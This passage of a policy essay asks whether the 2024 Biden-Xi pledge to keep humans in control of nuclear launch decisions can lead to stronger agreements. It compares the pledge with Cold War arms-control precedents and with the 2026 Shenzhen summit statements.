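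The pledge could become harder to keep in the same way. China is enlarging its arsenal, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, many at higher readiness, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The Irregular Warfare Center says military AI is accelerating in the United States, Russia and China at once. Neither trend means that any of the three will automate a launch, but a faster response would look more valuable than it does now if new weapons left leaders with less warning or if a rival appeared to have automated.

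In the game, the more valuable it is to automate alone, the more each state has to trust the other, even before cheating becomes the better choice. When automating alone is worth 3, A keeps humans as long as it is more than 67% confident that B will do the same. At 3.5, A needs to be more than 80% confident, and at 3.9 more than 95%, although both states would still be better off if both kept humans. As the required confidence rises, a vague promise that nobody can check may no longer be enough.

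Above 4, keeping the promise means giving something up. A government in that position could build the automatic system, openly or in secret, or it could keep humans in charge and pay for more submarines or mobile command posts, so that its leaders wouldn't have to rush a launch decision. If it chose the more expensive option partly because of the pledge, the pledge would have the depth it lacked in 2024. Until some state faces that choice, nobody can know how strong the pledge is.

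## Have earlier low-cost agreements led to more, and has this one?

A crisis would show how strong the pledge is, but a safer way to learn something about it is to ask whether it has led to anything. Sullivan defended the Lima sentence as a "straightforward proposition" and a good place to start, according to a Bloomberg report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. That defence works only if somebody goes further. Governments have made easy promises about weapons before, and enough time has passed to see what followed.

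### How a small promise can grow

Suppose an American diplomat wants China to agree that neither country will let software attack the other's nuclear command system. Since the Lima agreement, the diplomat can skip the argument about whether machines should decide on nuclear war and present the new rule as a way to protect human control of that decision. An attack that shut off a leader's warning systems would weaken that control.

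A promise can also lead officials to define its terms. If a minister has to tell parliament that the country keeps humans in control of its nuclear weapons, someone in the ministry must work out what counts as control. But that happens only if someone asks the minister, which is easier for critics to do when they can quote a public promise.

Timing may also matter, because a government can give up a weapon more easily before companies build it, officers' careers depend on it or war plans rely on it. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) lists the wish to stay flexible while a technology is new as one obstacle to agreement. It also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would cover capabilities that remain in flux "for years rather than months". If that is right, governments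 have longer to agree on limits than the pace of AI research suggests.

An easy promise can lead governments to agree to more, but they can just as easily stop there because they already have the publicity. Four earlier agreements include examples of both outcomes. Because these are famous cases rather than a random sample, they can show how a first step succeeds or fails, but not how often. Where further steps did follow, they might have happened without the first agreement.

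### Two treaties from the 1970s

In the Seabed Treaty of 1971, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many other states agreed not to put nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. They gave up very little, because submarines already hid missiles at sea and the treaty did not restrict submarines. A launcher fixed to the seabed would have been harder to maintain than a submarine and, once an enemy found it, much easier to destroy.

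The Soviet Union originally proposed banning all military uses of the seabed. The United States refused, partly because its navy tracked Soviet submarines with listening devices there. The negotiators therefore limited the ban to weapons that nobody minded giving up. In the treaty, the parties also promised to keep negotiating to prevent an arms race on the seabed. They held review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989, but these led to no further treaty. No state is known to have broken the ban, but the treaty probably had little to do with that, since fixed launchers on the seabed never became more attractive than submarines.

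The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, had a much worse start. It was another easy promise for the United States, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced the country's biological weapons in November 1969, after advisers told him they added little to an arsenal that included nuclear ones. The convention did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

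The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its secret biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

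This programme was decades older than the convention, which did nothing to stop it. The American promise was honest, but it did not reassure the people who most needed to believe it. Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy head, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991. Similarly, a government may keep a promise of human control over nuclear launch for years while its rival's officers assume it is lying.

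The convention did lead to a further agreement, but on chemical weapons. In 1968 Britain had proposed dealing with biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons, which armies valued more, until later. The Soviet Union objected to separating the two until 1971. Critics of the Lima sentence similarly warn that a narrow promise lets governments neglect the harder problem. The convention committed its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and in 1993 they opened for signature a treaty that, unlike the convention, has inspectors. The treaty's members have since destroyed all the stockpiles they declared.

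It is hard to say how much of that was due to the 1972 promise. In the twenty-one years that followed, Iraq's gas attacks and the end of the Cold War probably did more. But the negotiators had seen what happens to a ban without inspection, and taking the easy part first did not prevent agreement on the hard part. The ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks for it, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

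### One sentence, from Geneva to Shenzhen

On 21 November 1985, after their first meeting, Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration is the closest precedent for the Lima sentence, because two rivals agreed on a short statement about nuclear war that committed neither to any particular action.

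Neither side gave up anything by making the statement, and both went on planning how to fight a nuclear war. Reagan had already used the same words in a radio address in 1982, and Leonid Brezhnev had said in 1981 that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war hoping to win it.

In December 1987, however, the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, while each side's inspectors watched the other, and in July 1991 they signed the first START agreement on long-range weapons. If the sentence caused even part of this, there is a strong case for promises that commit countries to little.

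The timing suggests that the Geneva sentence didn't cause much. American and Soviet negotiators had begun talks on these weapons in March 1985, eight months before the Geneva meeting. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms, and the 1987 treaty became possible when he stopped insisting that any deal on these missiles also limit Reagan's missile defence programme. The Geneva statement also included practical commitments, which had people assigned to carry them out. The two leaders agreed to speed up the arms talks and to have experts study centres for reducing nuclear risk, which the two governments set up under a 1987 agreement. The sentence may have helped by showing each leader that the other wanted to end the confrontation, but it's difficult to separate that from the effect of the meeting itself.

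Later leaders repeated the sentence under different political conditions, so the outcomes can be compared. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in June 2021 and opened talks on strategic stability, or how to keep either side from having reason to strike first. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), the two sides had met three times when Washington broke off the talks over the invasion of Ukraine. The five nuclear-weapon states had affirmed the sentence together in January 2022, a month before the invasion began. Three days into the invasion, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a special alert.

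The third reuse came on 19 November 2026, when Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump put the sentence in their joint declaration at the first summit of the three countries' leaders, which Xi hosted in Shenzhen. Chinese media had already carried remarks in which Xi quoted it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three presidents also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they gave no date for it and, as the Arms Control Association notes, set out no steps to limit arsenals or manage risks.

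The same sentence came shortly before a treaty that destroyed thousands of missiles and shortly before a war that ended the talks. In each case, the outcome depended on what the leaders wanted and whether they had negotiators at work. The sentence has lasted 41 years, but no government has turned it into a rule about what a state must do. Its wide acceptance may have made it more useful to leaders who want to look responsible without negotiating. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association called its return in Shenzhen positive but added, "We need much more than rhetoric", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

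### Missiles with no targets

On 14 January 1994 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed that by the end of May they would stop aiming their long-range nuclear missiles at each other's countries. Technicians removed the targets from the missiles' guidance computers. Some older American missiles could not work without a target, so crews pointed them at the open ocean.

This pledge, known as detargeting, is the only one of the four precedents that, like human control of launch, concerns a software setting no outsider can check. It was also easy to undo, so the two countries gave up little. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair and two colleagues pointed out in 1997 that crews could reload the wartime targets within seconds, and that a Russian missile launched by accident would switch back to its wartime target by itself.

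Russia made similar agreements with Britain and China in 1994, and China and the United States made theirs in 1998. In January 2022, the five nuclear-weapon states said in a statement that none of their weapons were aimed at one another or at any other state. These agreements probably resulted from the original 1994 pledge, since later governments copied its formula.

But the pledge widened without getting stricter. Both countries kept large numbers of missiles ready to launch within minutes. In 1998 they agreed to share early-warning data, which would have made a false alarm less dangerous. In 2000 they agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for this purpose, but it never opened.

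Some evidence also suggests that the promise became a substitute for doing more. In his State of the Union address on 24 January 1995, Clinton told Congress that no Russian missile was pointed at the children of America. The next morning, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and suspected it was a missile from an American submarine. They sent the warning to Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was reportedly activated for the first time. Detargeting hadn't changed how the warning system worked or how little time Yeltsin had to respond. Clinton's statement may have been literally true, but it could easily have led his listeners to think the danger was smaller than it was.

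### Proposals to build on Lima

Experts outside government, more than officials, have treated the Lima sentence as a first step. In May 2026, ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argued that Lima had shown major powers could agree on this subject, and that Trump and Xi could reaffirm the commitment and perhaps go further. It suggested that they discuss an AI hotline and how to handle AI errors in a crisis.

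In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai made more detailed proposals, which The Straits Times describes in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The Lima sentence gave them a principle to extend, but it did not bring them together, since both belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

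Jiang asked the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they could not use identical language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The Lima sentence allows this. An American official might read "human control" as requiring an officer to check the sensor data before the president decides, while a Chinese official reads it as requiring only that Xi give the order. Both governments could then honestly say that they keep the promise. A shared definition would settle which reading is right, and one government would probably have to change its practice.

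The proposals on cyberattacks would extend the pledge beyond decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed a red line against AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, alongside one against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons. An autonomous program might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

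These rules would still let a person order a cyberattack on a nuclear command system. The victim's screens would still go dark, and its leader would have just as much reason to fear that missiles were coming. A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would address this danger, but governments would find it much harder to accept because intelligence agencies probably want access to those systems. Sisson's and Jiang's versions look like a sensible second step because they require more than Lima, but governments would still give up fairly little.

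Jiang also wanted a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for such incidents, although the idea was already circulating and there is no sign that they took it from Jiang. Calls might go unanswered. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom the same article cites, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A delay that long could be a problem because an automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes.

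Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. In China, the job of negotiating them would fall to the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles both AI and nuclear weapons. The American government divides the subject among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. This is a reason for the lack of progress, since the Geneva statement of 1985 led to a treaty partly because negotiators were already in place.

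### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, before Putin joined them. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. According to The Straits Times, Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

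On its face, this is a much bigger promise than the one at Lima. It would cover invasions, blockades and large conventional missile strikes as well as nuclear launches, since all of these are major military actions. If both countries really accepted the rule, they would have gone from restricting one decision that neither wanted to automate to restricting many decisions in which their armed forces are eager to use AI.

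It's hard to conclude much from Bessent's wording, though. In his first phrase, the machine makes the decision and a human is "involved" in it, which is nearly the reverse of what Biden and Xi said. It would be unfair to read a television answer as closely as a treaty, but there is no treaty, and VOA reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement.

By widening the promise, Trump and Xi lost the clarity that had made the original easy to agree on. A commander might approve an air campaign and leave software to pick several hundred targets over the next week. The commander could claim to have kept the promise because a human was involved in starting the operation. Someone who thinks each large strike is a major military action would say that letting software pick the targets broke it. A nuclear launch leaves far less room for this kind of dispute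 because everyone can identify the order that starts it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. His warning supports the kind of definition Jiang wanted, which the Shenzhen understanding lacks.

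The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), instead presents Xi's general call to keep AI under human control as his own request, not as something Trump accepted. Xi had already urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" at the White House on 24 September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

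The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have made his general appeal, Trump may have replied that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and Bessent may have taken this as an agreement. China's silence on the military part doesn't prove it disagreed, since its first account of the Lima meeting also left out a line on military AI that its second account included. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting did include a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, which appeared before Washington had published its own account.

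But it is hard to hold a country to a promise that only the other side has described. If China's armed forces announced next year that software would run part of their air defences without human approval, an American diplomat could object by quoting a treasury secretary's television interview. A Chinese diplomat could reply that Beijing had never said that.

Bessent also told CNBC that the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He said American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he does not seem to have expected the promise to hold back American technology. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

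### The declaration with no AI clause

The three-power declaration of the same day might have given the pledge the Russian signature it most lacked. On 11 November the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, cited people familiar with the summit preparations as saying that the proposals under discussion included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA* relays the report in some detail. Washington also wanted to discuss the size of the three arsenals, but Beijing refused and offered to discuss nuclear transparency instead.

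The declaration printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) has four numbered points. The presidents committed to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and repeated the 1985 sentence while promising a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration contains nothing about AI or who decides on a launch.

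Russia may be to blame. It had opposed similar language at the treaty conference in the spring, and Diário de Notícias says that it was warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear systems and had not publicly joined the understanding between Beijing and Washington. Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* attributes this wariness to concern that such limits could reduce Russia's freedom of action. If Russia had only disliked discussing the rule in front of everyone else, it should have accepted it at a small meeting of nuclear powers hosted by a friendly government.

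Still, nobody has published a draft with an AI clause, so we don't know whether one existed or, if it did, who removed it. Fakti itself stressed that the three countries had confirmed only that they were consulting about a meeting, not that they had agreed on a document. Preparations were going slowly, so negotiators may have run out of time to agree on a clause. Trump may also not have wanted a joint text on AI, since he strongly opposes international rules on it. The missing clause makes a deeper Russian objection somewhat more likely, but it is weak evidence because the other two presidents did not publish the sentence by themselves either.

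Before the Woodside meeting of November 2023, the same newspaper had reported too optimistically that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads (Breaking Defense, *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023). A year later they agreed on the nuclear part, in a softer form. The 2026 report may likewise have been early, and the promised dialogue on nuclear risks would be an obvious place to raise the subject again.

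That dialogue has little substance so far. According to The Korea Times, Putin acknowledged after the summit that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would keep coordinating. The Arms Control Association reports that Chinese and American officials have not met to discuss nuclear arms control since November 2023, apart from quiet conversations this year about American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing. But the association noted that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before China will negotiate, which could be an opening.

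Trump's remarks that morning show what a more demanding agreement would involve. He told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 of his, which he said was "a hard thing" for him to do. Repeating a sentence from 1985 was easy by comparison, and adding one on human control would have been nearly as easy. The two sides left it out anyway, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes that easy promises will come first and harder ones later.

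### Two years after Lima

The public record of what the leaders have said about human control looks like this.

| Date | Who | Words on human control of AI or launch | Mentions nuclear use? | Who published it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes | Both governments |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi, to Trump | AI should always remain under human control | No | Chinese state media |
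| 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi and Putin | None | Yes, in the 1985 sentence | Joint declaration |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent, describing what Trump and Xi agreed | SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | No | Television interview |

The newest American and Chinese promise, the Trump-Xi understanding, therefore covers more decisions than the one at Lima but has less substance. Its terms are vaguer than those it would replace, only one government has described it as an agreement, and no written version is known to have appeared by early December. The three-power declaration repeats earlier commitments, but none on AI.

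There has been some progress outside these texts. Congress wrote a related principle into American law a month after Lima, and 118 states, none of them nuclear-armed, voted for resolution 80/23, which cites the Lima statement. The new channel for AI incidents could become useful. It also matters that a president who rejects international rules on AI agreed to anything on the subject with Xi, if Bessent's account is right. But it's hard to credit Lima with much of this. The law restated part of an older American policy, and the AI incidents of 2026 gave both governments a reason to want a channel even if Biden and Xi had not met in Peru.

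Two years is too soon to call the pledge a failure as a first step. The chemical weapons treaty came 21 years after the biological one, and in 1986 the Geneva sentence had not yet led to a treaty either. Perry World House is fairly hopeful, and argues that governments may find it easier to agree on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on many other questions about either. It also notes that governments have not formally committed to renounce even a launch by AI, the easiest scenario to disavow. A binding commitment would be difficult for Washington because American law arguably prevents a president from accepting such a limit without Congress, as Breaking Defense noted in 2023.

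So far the pledge has developed more like detargeting than like the Geneva statement. Governments have repeated and broadened it, but none has agreed to define it, even though a definition would require no inspectors and reveal no secrets about where missiles are or how their codes work. The reason may be that if the United States and China wrote down what a human must know and be able to refuse before a launch, each would have to check whether its own command system met the standard.
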